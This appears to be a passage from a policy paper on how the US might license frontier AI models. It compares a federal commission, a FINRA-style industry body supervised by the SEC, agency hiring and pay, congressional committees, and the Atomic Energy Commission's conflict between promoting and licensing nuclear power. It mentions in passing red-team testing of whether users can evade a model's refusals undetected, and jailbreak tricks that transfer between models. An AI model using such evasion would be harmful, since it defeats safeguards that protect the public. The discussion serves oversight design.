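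### The network-breaking model before a commission

Congress could create a five-member commission, give it CAISI's staff, and require four votes for a licence. The commission's staff would follow training, so the developer whose model can break into well-defended networks would tell the commission about that ability long before release. An inspector at the company could check who was using the model internally. ControlAI's version would also require internal use to follow the risk plan in the training licence.

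The developer could ask for a trial with companies that maintain widely used software. If the commission copied the FDA's rule for early trials, the trial could begin after 30 days unless the staff objected. These companies would start repairing their systems while CAISI tested whether the developer could catch someone who got around the public version's refusals. The commission would then vote on general release and publish its reasons, leaving out the details of the attacks. A competitor a few months behind could read what it would have to prove, which no developer could do under the White House's secret standard.

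The stricter plans could leave defenders without useful AI models. ControlAI's plan would let the regulator forbid a model to access outside networks, even with the network owner's permission, if the regulator judged the scope of access unsafe. Sanders and Casar's agency would ensure that dangerous capabilities are removed, including the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. Developers probably can't remove that ability without making the model worse at finding flaws for defenders to fix.

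Suppose the tests show that a skilled user can still get past the safeguards without being caught, and the commission votes three to two for general release. General release requires four votes, so the model stays with its trial customers. The developer's chief executive calls the president, who dismisses the two commissioners who voted no. The developer still has no licence, because only three members remain, and the president has to nominate at least one new commissioner for Senate confirmation.

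## An industry-funded body supervised by the SEC

A private licensing body might be harder for the president to control than a federal commission, because he can dismiss a commissioner but not the directors of an ordinary private company. AI companies would fund the body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, and the Trump administration considered a version that would report to the SEC. Both plans copied FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers.

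### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit company that took its present form in 2007. It operates under a 1938 law that lets brokers regulate themselves through associations registered with the SEC. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public now has to join by law. FINRA's member firms, about 3,200 in all, employ more than 600,000 registered brokers.

A new firm applies for FINRA membership by showing its business plan, its finances and who will supervise its staff. FINRA normally has 180 days to decide and can limit what the firm may do. Individual brokers have to pass exams. FINRA's approval thus works much like a licence for firms and people. But The Tribune's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* points out that FINRA has little involvement in vetting investment products before they go on sale. Vetting products would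 be the main job of an AI body.

FINRA charges its members fees that depend mostly on their revenue, staff and trading. It spends more than $1 billion a year without any money from Congress.

When FINRA wants a new rule, it sends a draft to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and has 45 days to decide. The SEC can extend the deadline to up to 240 days and can change FINRA's rules itself. FINRA's examiners inspect member firms, visiting riskier ones more often.

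If FINRA finds serious violations, its lawyers can bring a case before a panel, usually one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion normally ends the firm's business with the public. The firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, which reviews the evidence afresh and can cancel or reduce the penalty. The firm can then appeal to a federal appeals court.

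### From Hassabis's essay to the White House

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, proposed a standards body with "substantial" funding, mostly from industry. The body would develop tests for dangerous cyber and biological skills and for signs of deception, and would work with the national laboratories on tests involving national security. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that developers had never seen. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that independent members would form a majority of the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

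Coverage would depend on a model's benchmark scores, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. Benchmark scores measure capability more directly than the criteria in the bills in Congress do. But a developer could not know before training whether the rules would apply, and the body would decide which companies it regulates.

Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis set no date for this second stage, which would be a true licence, and did not say who would decide that the tests were ready.

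Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, quickly endorsed the idea, as did Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also praised it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power, from its first day, to block a release.

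On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set its safety standards. According to Claims Journal's version of the report, the funding, the kinds of test and the SEC's exact role were unclear. Bloomberg described the plan as closer to the voluntary review in Trump's June order than to the export controls on Anthropic, so submission would probably have been voluntary, at least at first.

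Officials then circulated a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. They briefed Trump and several AI companies in mid-August. Trump called Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg that month. Zuckerberg opposed the idea and urged that anyone appointed to the body share Trump's light-touch views. He had argued in an essay that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China.

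Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also objected. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that the three men worried about who would sit on the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to create it. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse".

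Those three companies kept working on the idea without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was developing a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September the planned body had a name, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The White House accord, signed a day after that report, instead had each company hire its own auditor.

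| | FINRA | Hassabis's body | Administration's plan | Companies' own authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is taking part compulsory? | Yes, by law | Not at first, but later a condition of release | Probably not at first | No |
| Who supervises it? | SEC | Federal government, agency not named | SEC | No public supervisor reported |
| Could it stop a release? | Rarely vets products | Yes, in the second stage | Unclear | Only if members agreed to obey |
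| Position in early December 2026 | Operating | Proposal | Stalled | Planned, with no public sign that it has opened |

The SEC plan is therefore dormant. It could return in the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations, because the Force's leader, Jay Clayton, knows FINRA well from his time at the SEC. So far he has shown more interest in incident reports, which the Force may recommend making mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He has also argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

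An executive order could not have created a full equivalent of FINRA. Brokers have to join FINRA because Congress made it illegal to do most of their business otherwise. No law requires AI companies to join an organization before releasing a model. The SEC's authority is also limited to securities. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, the SEC could punish them for misleading investors about a dangerous model, but it could not stop them from releasing one. Both the second stage of Hassabis's plan and the SEC's supervision of it would need a statute.

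### Why a private body might do the job better

The best argument for a private body is that it can pay competitive salaries. The main federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, far below what experienced researchers earn at a frontier company. FINRA sets its own salaries and pays its chief executive about $3 million. An AI body with the same freedom could hire people who have built and tested frontier models.

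The body's funding would also be more reliable, since a budget fight in Congress would not interrupt its work. If the body cost $500 million a year, five times what the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized for CAISI, and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $100 million. That is about 3% of the average annual AI spending of a developer that just reaches the top tier of the July FRONTIER Act.

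A private company can also buy computing time without following federal purchasing rules. Hassabis hoped to have his proposed body running before the end of the year. That now looks very unlikely, but politics caused the delay, not any difficulty in setting up a non-profit.

Government agencies could have some of the same advantages. Congress lets several financial regulators, including the SEC, pay more than the standard federal scale, and it could fund an office in the Commerce Department with fees on developers. A private body could still offer higher salaries at the top of the pay range, where the hardest people to replace tend to be.

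### Five members and one examiner

FINRA has thousands of members, so it can risk angering any one of them. An AI body with five main members would get about a fifth of its funding from each. While membership was voluntary, a company that disliked its test results could leave, and the body would lose that funding.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded body to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. FINRA's main safeguard is that public members of its board must outnumber industry members. The three writers are not convinced this is enough, because public members can develop their own conflicts of interest.

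One proposal would split the work by who pays for it. Money from outside the industry would fund the people who define "safe", while the companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Independent institutions such as RAND would run the evaluations. Each company would also promise, in a single commitment lasting several years, both funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This is much better than a single industry fund, but someone would still have to find the outside money, and the obvious source is Congress.

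Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk objected because they were worried about competitors. All three run companies that would lose a lot if the industry slowed, but their objection is reasonable. A board that chooses the benchmarks can choose ones its members' models already pass. It could also make testing so expensive that a sixth company struggles to enter the market.

Competition law is a particular problem for the slowdown power. Rival companies that agree to delay their products risk an antitrust suit, whatever their reasons. Courts have given FINRA's predecessor and the stock exchanges some protection from such suits because the SEC supervises them. The authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have no such supervisor. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission has warned against using safety concerns to build an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent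 Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the record of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. That role would include writing technical tests but not deciding whether the public should bear a catastrophic risk.

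### A supervisor that knows securities

The SEC has decades of experience supervising private regulators, and it understands brokers well enough to judge whether FINRA treated one fairly. But it employs mainly lawyers, accountants and economists, so it would struggle to judge a disputed test of a model's hacking ability. It would have to accept the private body's answer or ask CAISI, and if it asked CAISI every time, CAISI might as well be the supervisor.

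Horse racing offers a precedent for this mismatch. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for racehorses, and put the Federal Trade Commission, which had no particular knowledge of horses, in charge of approving them. The arrangement has worked well enough to produce national rules, but a bad rule about racehorses does much less damage than a bad decision about a model that can attack power grids.

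Approval would also be too slow. If the SEC took its full 240 days to review a change to a benchmark, Hassabis's quarterly updates would be almost three rounds behind. The SEC could instead approve a general method and let the body change individual tests within it. That would avoid the delay, but the private body would make more of the important choices alone, which creates a legal problem.

### How much power a private body can hold

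The Supreme Court has long limited Congress's ability to give government power to private groups. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld a new coal law because the producers only proposed prices and a federal commission decided. Private regulators have depended on that distinction between proposing and deciding ever since.

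*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) tested this arrangement. FINRA had begun a fast-track case to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage, for allegedly disobeying an earlier FINRA order. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but the expulsion could have taken effect first and put it out of business. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had passed. The court was ruling only on a request for a temporary order, and it did not hold that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

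Later that month, the Court voted six to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* to let the Federal Communications Commission rely on help from a private non-profit. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service in poor and rural areas. The non-profit estimates how much money the fund needs, and the commission uses the estimate to set the charge. The Court upheld the arrangement because the commission kept the final decision. A few days later, the Court told lower courts to reconsider challenges to the horse-racing authority in light of that ruling. One of those courts had accepted the authority's power to write rules but not its power to enforce them, because the Federal Trade Commission could review a penalty only after the authority had imposed it.

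These cases suggest that an AI body could safely write tests, run them and recommend a decision. Refusing a first licence is riskier, although unlike an expulsion it leaves the developer where it was. Withdrawing a model already in use would be closest to *Alpine*, since a small developer might depend on that one product. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the SEC to confirm each refusal or suspension before it takes effect, which is practical because there are only about five main applicants.

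*Slaughter* also implies that a private board the president cannot remove should not make the final decision on a licence. The SEC would have to make that decision, and the president can now almost certainly dismiss the SEC's commissioners. If Congress strengthens the design against a constitutional challenge, it therefore leaves licensing less protected from the president.

Appointing the board publicly would not avoid this. The Supreme Court held in *Lebron* (1995) that a corporation is part of the government if a special law creates it for public purposes and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The SEC already supervises a similar body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The SEC appoints the board's members, and companies' fees pay for its work. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the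 SEC must be able to dismiss those members at will. An AI body set up this way would keep the fees and probably the higher salaries, and the companies it licenses would not choose its directors. It looks like a better model than FINRA, although it would be no more independent of the president.

### Writing the rules or checking them

A FINRA for AI would write the rules itself, and with compulsory membership, a developer could not switch to a more lenient examiner. The licensed private auditors in the July FRONTIER Act would instead check developers against rules that Commerce had written.

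A single body removes the temptation to win clients by being lenient, but it gives the industry a say in what the tests require. An error in its tests would also affect every developer, whereas several auditors might catch one another's mistakes. Congress could combine the two approaches, as Hassabis suggests, by having the central body use outside auditors for some of the work.

### The network-breaking model before an industry body

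In the voluntary stage, the developer whose model can break into well-defended networks would share it up to 30 days before release. The body's staff would probably be good at attacking the public version while the developer tried to catch them, because some would recently have done the same work at a frontier company. They would also hold the record of the attacks and similar material from every other developer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such a body would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

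Even if the staff found that a skilled user could get past the safeguards without being caught, the developer could still release the model to everyone. Hassabis's plan does not say whether the body would publish the result. The developer could also keep using the model internally, since the review concerns release.

In the compulsory stage, a model would have to pass before it could be deployed in the United States. Hassabis describes only a pass or a fail, not a limited release to companies that maintain widely used software. Unless the rules added that option, the companies defending that software would have to wait as long as everyone else for access.

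A competitor a few months behind the developer would face the same test, but one of its executives might sit on the body's board. That executive should take no part in the decision on the developer's licence and should not see the attack record, which could help a competitor as much as a criminal. If the body refused the licence, the developer could appeal to the SEC and argue that a competitor had influenced the result. The commissioners are well qualified to investigate a conflict of interest, but they would need CAISI to tell them whether the safeguards worked.

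## How soon each home could hire experts and start deciding

An industry-funded body might hire testers quickly, but its supervisor would still need some of its own, and so would every other home. Supporters of existing agencies and supporters of a new one disagree most directly about how soon work could begin. An existing agency has lawyers, secure buildings and a payroll on the day the law passes, while a new one can choose its staff and procedures for this one job. Earlier cases suggest that both sides overrate the agency's age. How soon work began has depended more on whether experienced people came with the new powers, and on funding and pay.

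### Four earlier starts

| Body | Law signed | Opened | First binding decision | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | July 2010 | July 2011 | First final rule, January 2012; first enforcement order, July 2012 | About 750 by the end of 2011 |
| Department of Homeland Security | November 2002 | January to March 2003 | At once, through the agencies it absorbed | More than 170,000, nearly all transferred |
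| Food and Drug Administration's tobacco centre | June 2009 | August 2009 | First rulings on new products, June 2013 | Several hundred by 2013 |
| Commerce Department's chip-subsidy office | August 2022 | Autumn 2022 | First final award, September 2024 | More than 140 after a year |

The CFPB is the best example for supporters of a new agency. A Treasury team spent a year preparing it, and it took over consumer-protection powers from seven agencies, along with some of their staff. But Senate Republicans blocked a director, and without one the bureau could not use its new powers over companies such as payday lenders. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012, during a disputed Senate recess. Although the bureau was well funded, it issued its first enforcement order, against the bank Capital One, six months after that appointment and two years after Congress created the bureau.

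An AI commission could lose time the same way, because it could not vote until the Senate confirmed enough members. It would also find recruiting harder than the CFPB did. The CFPB was looking for lawyers and bank examiners when unemployment was high, and few people who can test a frontier model are out of work.

Homeland Security opened much faster because it mostly moved people who were already doing their jobs. Border officers, for example, kept the same powers after the merger. Congress could move CAISI's testers into a new commission almost as quickly. But the merger went less well. A House investigation found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which the department had absorbed, had too few trained and experienced staff when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. The department later received a new power over security at chemical plants, and after more than four years it had not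 approved any security plans.

The tobacco centre is the closest of the four to licensing. In 2009 Congress told the FDA to review new tobacco products before they went on sale. The FDA had reviewed drugs for decades, but it had few tobacco scientists and a new legal standard to interpret. It took four years to rule on the first six products, allowing two and refusing four. By then companies had sent it more than 3,500 applications. Fees from tobacco companies gave the centre plenty of money, but Congress's audit office found that it had spent less than half of them by the end of 2012, partly because hiring took so long.

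Products that reached the market before a cut-off date in 2011 could stay there during the review, so the delay did their makers little harm. Newer products had to wait. A frontier licensing law would need a similar rule for models already in use, and developers would rush to release new ones before its cut-off date.

With about five applicants, an AI office should not build up a queue like that. The Commerce Department's chip-subsidy office is a more encouraging precedent. It sat inside NIST, had its own money for staff, and recruited investors and engineers from private companies. But companies cooperated with that office because they wanted its money, and a developer about to be refused a license would not cooperate.

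Giving an existing agency a new job can also leave basic questions open for years. By June 2026, CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents was already late. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that month that, four years after Congress passed the law, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. Defining "sufficient" safeguards for frontier AI will be at least as hard.

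### The deadlines in the bills

The July FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for three sets of rules, but none of the four bodies made its first new regulatory decision that quickly. The act requires the normal public procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and answers them. In 2009 Congress's audit office found that the 16 federal rules it studied took about four years on average. A statutory deadline helps, but the worst consequence of missing one is usually a lawsuit in which a court orders the agency to act faster.

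Other deadlines also run past the 180 days. Large developers would have a year from the law's passage to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. The biggest would have a year to retain a licensed assessor, starting when the first assessor with room for a client got its licence, and their assessor would report at least every six months. Even if the under secretary finished the rules and licensed an assessor on day 180, the first assessment could arrive two years after the law passed without anyone missing a deadline.

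The emergency power could come sooner. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an order depends on the secretary's finding of imminent catastrophic risk, not on the three sets of rules. The SAFE AI Act similarly provides emergency powers almost at once and allows about 18 months for most of the rest. In both cases, the government could stop a model well before it had a regular way to identify which ones to stop.

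The AI Kill Switch Act has the shortest deadline for rules, at 90 days. The House text itself defines the covered companies and incidents, so Homeland Security could probably issue an order before its rules were ready. But companies' duties to maintain an off switch and report incidents would begin only once the rules were in place. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing, Biometric Update reports. That deadline is more plausible, because the department's laboratories could begin with the staff and computers they have.

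Developers moved much faster than any of these schedules in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 in July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, an average gap of five weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about eight weeks after the administration cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6. At Anthropic's pace, a developer would release about five models in 180 days and about fifteen in 18 months. A sensible law would allow minor updates without a new licence, so the agency would make fewer decisions than that. Even so, rules that name particular tests would be several models out of date by the time they took effect.

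What developers may do during the wait matters most. If release requires approval and the office isn't ready, a developer whose model can break into well-defended networks can't release it, and neither can a competitor with a similar model. If developers don't need approval until the rules take effect, both can sell to anyone. Congress could avoid both results with a temporary rule requiring developers to send each new model to CAISI and letting them release it after, say, 60 days unless the commerce secretary objected in writing. CAISI could start reviewing models with its present staff, though probably not many at once.

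These cases suggest a rough timeline. A Commerce office that kept CAISI might be testing under the new law within a few months and have full rules in one to two years. A new agency that received CAISI's staff might need another year, mostly for appointments, office space and computer systems. A new agency without that staff could easily take three years or more. BIS could send a letter immediately, but it would need as long as any other agency to write a domestic licensing standard.

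### Who can pay for experts

Most federal offices pay staff under the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with extra pay in expensive cities. NIST groups the grades into broader bands, which gives managers more choice over starting pay, but its ordinary top salary is the same. The other agencies under consideration have more flexibility on pay.

| Employer | Who sets the pay | Approximate ceiling |
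|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office in Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security | General Schedule or a similar scale | $197,200 in 2026 |
| Federal post approved as "critical" | Special approval for each post | About $253,000 |
| Homeland Security's cyber service | The department, under a separate law | A little over $255,000 at its launch in 2021, and more in rare cases |
| SEC, CFPB and other financial regulators | Each regulator, taking account of the others' pay | Around $300,000 |
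| National laboratory run by a contractor | The contractor | Government generally reimburses up to about $670,000 |
| Private standards body | Its board | None |

AI developers pay far more than most of these. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs often receive twice the pay cap for nearly all government workers, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. That works out to roughly $390,000 and close to $1 million. These totals probably include company shares, which are worth less to someone who cannot sell them yet, but no discount for that would close the gap.

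The shares create a second problem. A federal employee cannot take part in a decision that affects their own finances, so an engineer who owns part of OpenAI could not work on OpenAI's licence or a competitor's. Shares in a private company may be harder to sell than listed shares, and an office with five licence applicants can't simply give the engineer other work.

Congress can grant special hiring powers, and technical agencies have used several. Direct hiring lets an office skip the usual ranking of candidates when skills are scarce, which saves weeks but doesn't raise pay. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an office borrow scientists for up to four years at their old salaries. They can come from universities, nonprofit groups and the national laboratories, but not from AI companies.

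A more generous pay power can take years to put into use. Congress let Homeland Security design its own pay system for cybersecurity specialists in December 2014, but the department didn't open it until November 2021 because it had to create new job categories, skill tests and pay bands. Copying a pay scale that already works would be much quicker. Congress did this for the CFPB by requiring its pay to be comparable with the Federal Reserve's. It could do the same for an office inside Commerce, so flexible pay isn't a reason to prefer a new agency.

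Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the sponsors' summary of FRONTIER includes such a clause. Under either proposal, an official would need to recruit AI experts within months, under rules that slow hiring and set pay at about a fifth of what senior people earn elsewhere.

The Federation of American Scientists points out that many top industry researchers have been seeking university posts, at much lower salaries, for more research freedom. A testing institute can offer some of that freedom, but a licensing office would find it harder because much of its work would concern trade secrets and methods of attack. Some specialists will also take a lower salary for a few years because they think the work is important, as Paul Christiano presumably did at CAISI's predecessor. An office can open with such people but must replace them when they leave.

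Security clearances add another delay. A top secret clearance often takes most of a year for someone who has never held one, so the first recruits might not be able to read the most sensitive test results until long after they arrived. The national laboratories and BIS have a head start on clearances.

### A contractor-run laboratory for Commerce

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that Commerce sponsor a National AI Laboratory, a federally funded research and development centre, to avoid the federal pay scale. A contractor would run it, as with most of Energy's laboratories, and could offer higher salaries and hire without the civil-service procedure.

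The laboratory would develop ways to measure what models can do, test them for security risks, and advise on which ones might need export controls. CAISI would stay in government and oversee it, and the two would exchange staff. The proposal describes a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, which would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That budget is larger than the amount the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized for CAISI.

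An AI laboratory would not open quickly. Federal rules require the department to show that no existing source can meet the need and that it has enough expertise to judge the contractor's work. Recent centres have taken about 18 months from announcement to operation. Commerce announced its cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract to the nonprofit MITRE in September 2014. Homeland Security created its first centre in April 2004, about 17 months after Congress authorized it. If Commerce started immediately, an AI laboratory would therefore open at about the time most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

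The requirement to show an unmet need might be the biggest obstacle, because Energy's laboratories already run frontier models on classified computers. The proposal's response is that their AI work is mainly about using models for science. That was a fair description of most of it, but Commerce could pay a laboratory to do more testing, which could begin within months. A separate laboratory makes more sense in the long run, especially for research on deception and loss of control, where Energy has published little.

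The proposal also acknowledges that some existing centres have drifted into work outside their original purpose, and that critics have accused the Energy Department of managing its laboratories too closely. As with those laboratories, a federal official would still have to make the licensing decision, and would need enough expert advice inside government to know when the contractor's testers were wrong. A contractor can therefore reduce CAISI's shortage of experts but not eliminate it.

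### How committees shape the choice

Each home answers to different committees in Congress. Their members write its laws, question its leaders and tend to defend its powers.

| Home | Main House committees | Main Senate committees |
|---|---|---|
| New Commerce office or CAISI | Energy and Commerce; Science | Commerce |
| BIS | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| Energy Department | Energy and Commerce; Science; Armed Services for nuclear weapons | Energy and Natural Resources; Armed Services for nuclear weapons |
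| Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Private body under the SEC | Financial Services | Banking |
| New agency | Not settled | Not settled |

A sponsor who wants a bill to advance has a reason to choose an agency that their own committee oversees. Party leaders and chamber officials decide which committee receives a bill, but its wording largely determines their choice. The July FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science, with the Speaker to set how long Science would have, according to the U.S. Congress record. The Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security, Broadband Breakfast reports. Two similar emergency powers are therefore before different committees, and neither committee has to consider whether the other's department would use the power better.

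The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put its programme in the Energy Department, but the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. If it passed, the senators who wrote the programme's rules would not be the ones who normally supervise the department.

Small changes can affect jurisdiction too. The June draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST, according to LawAI. The Science Committee oversees NIST, so the move might have weakened the committee's claim to oversee frontier testing. Splitting the draft did help some of it advance. The Science Committee approved 11 bills in July, and in September Obernolte told Saxena that the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. As of September, the provisions on catastrophic risk, which matter most for licensing, had not yet had a hearing.

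Several Democrats want a select committee, a special committee set up for one subject, to bring the Senate's work on AI together. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for one on 9 September, and Senator Luján followed on 24 September. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that the new committee would complement the existing ones (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). It would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the Senate's work, but his letter did not propose its members or set out its jurisdiction in detail. In November, Senator John Hickenlooper pressed both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to create one.

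The senators who would lose influence are less keen. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer has not taken a position.

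Schumer's record gives the sceptics some support. In 2023 he held nine closed forums on AI for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the resulting report emphasized funding and had little on safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* says earlier working groups and new committees produced only basic proposals and road maps. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties, but a caucus is informal and can't send a bill to the floor.

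A select committee that can write legislation can work fast. The House created one for homeland security in June 2002. It settled the conflicts between the standing committees' recommendations, and the House passed the bill on 26 July, about five weeks after the select committee began. A similar committee for AI could compare Commerce, Energy and a new agency in one bill. Most select committees only investigate and advise, and one of that kind would add another set of hearings.

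Sponsors might also avoid the committees by attaching licensing to a must-pass bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests such bills as one way around a veto, though he thinks a separate AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. In November, members of both parties were already trying to add chip-export rules to the annual defence bill. The Armed Services committees write that bill, and they know the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories well but have little to do with NIST. A licensing section they wrote might lean towards secrecy and military uses, and would probably get less public debate than a separate bill.

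Congressional oversight can remain divided long after the law passes. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that Homeland Security's leaders answered to at least 88 committees and subcommittees. It recommended one main committee in each chamber, but other committees kept much of their jurisdiction. The head of a small AI office with that many overseers would spend much of the first year testifying.

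## Promoting an industry and licensing it in the same agency

In 1956, after a dispute over a reactor permit, a congressional committee asked its staff whether a separate agency should handle nuclear licensing. The staff advised against it, mainly because they doubted that qualified people would take jobs that involved only regulation. The shortage of experts helped keep promotion and licensing together until 1974, when Congress separated them. The Departments of Commerce and Energy, two of the leading candidates to license AI, also promote the industry they would regulate.

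The usual name for the danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees at the public's expense. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that capture was the normal result of regulation, because a few companies with a lot at stake in a rule will spend heavily to shape it, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. Any regulator can be captured, but a dual mission adds a second problem. Officials who must help an industry grow have a legitimate reason to approve its products even if nobody lobbies them. Past failures have usually had several causes, and separating the two missions would have removed only some of them.

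### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and licensing it. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type engineers understood much less well than ordinary water-cooled reactors. The site was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers said there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony.

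The commissioners granted a construction permit by three votes to one. According to the NRC's history of its predecessor, Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that "we are doing something that we ordinarily would not do", because waiting for reasonable assurance of safety might delay a very important programme. This is a clear example of a dual mission changing a licensing decision.

Trade unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961 because the AEC could still settle the safety questions before licensing the reactor to operate. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The accident did not harm the public, so the commissioners as well as the advisers could claim some support from it.

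Thin staffing caused other problems. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. Over the same period, the average time to get a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Any licensing agency would have struggled with that workload.

But a staff shortage does not explain how the AEC handled safety research. The agency took money from tests of existing reactor designs and spent it on breeder reactor development. In late 1970 and early 1971, small-scale experiments in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling might not work as designed. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated leak without reaching the core. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from its own oversight committee, partly because they could weaken support for the breeder programme. A regulator that did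 not also promote reactors would have had much less reason to hide the results.

The AEC had already tried a milder form of separation in 1961, when it moved its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office and put them under a director who reported to the commissioners. The same commissioners still ran both promotion and regulation, and the money was diverted and the results hidden after this change.

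By 1974, according to another NRC account, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should promote the industry and another should license it. Critics hoped the split would make regulation stricter, while President Nixon wanted it to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo. About 1,970 AEC employees went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and 6,320 went to a research agency. The research agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

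Four years after the NRC opened, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Carter's inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, found that the NRC had kept many of its predecessor's habits. The inquiry's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* quotes an NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". It also criticized the NRC for labelling a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, which let the agency license each plant without solving the problem. The inquiry thought the label might be a convenient way to put off difficult decisions. The plant's training for control-room operators had met NRC standards that the inquiry called "shallow", according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*.

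An AI office could easily fall into the same habit, because a trick that gets past one model's refusals often works on others. Officials could call this weakness an industry-wide problem and license every model that has it.

### The Minerals Management Service

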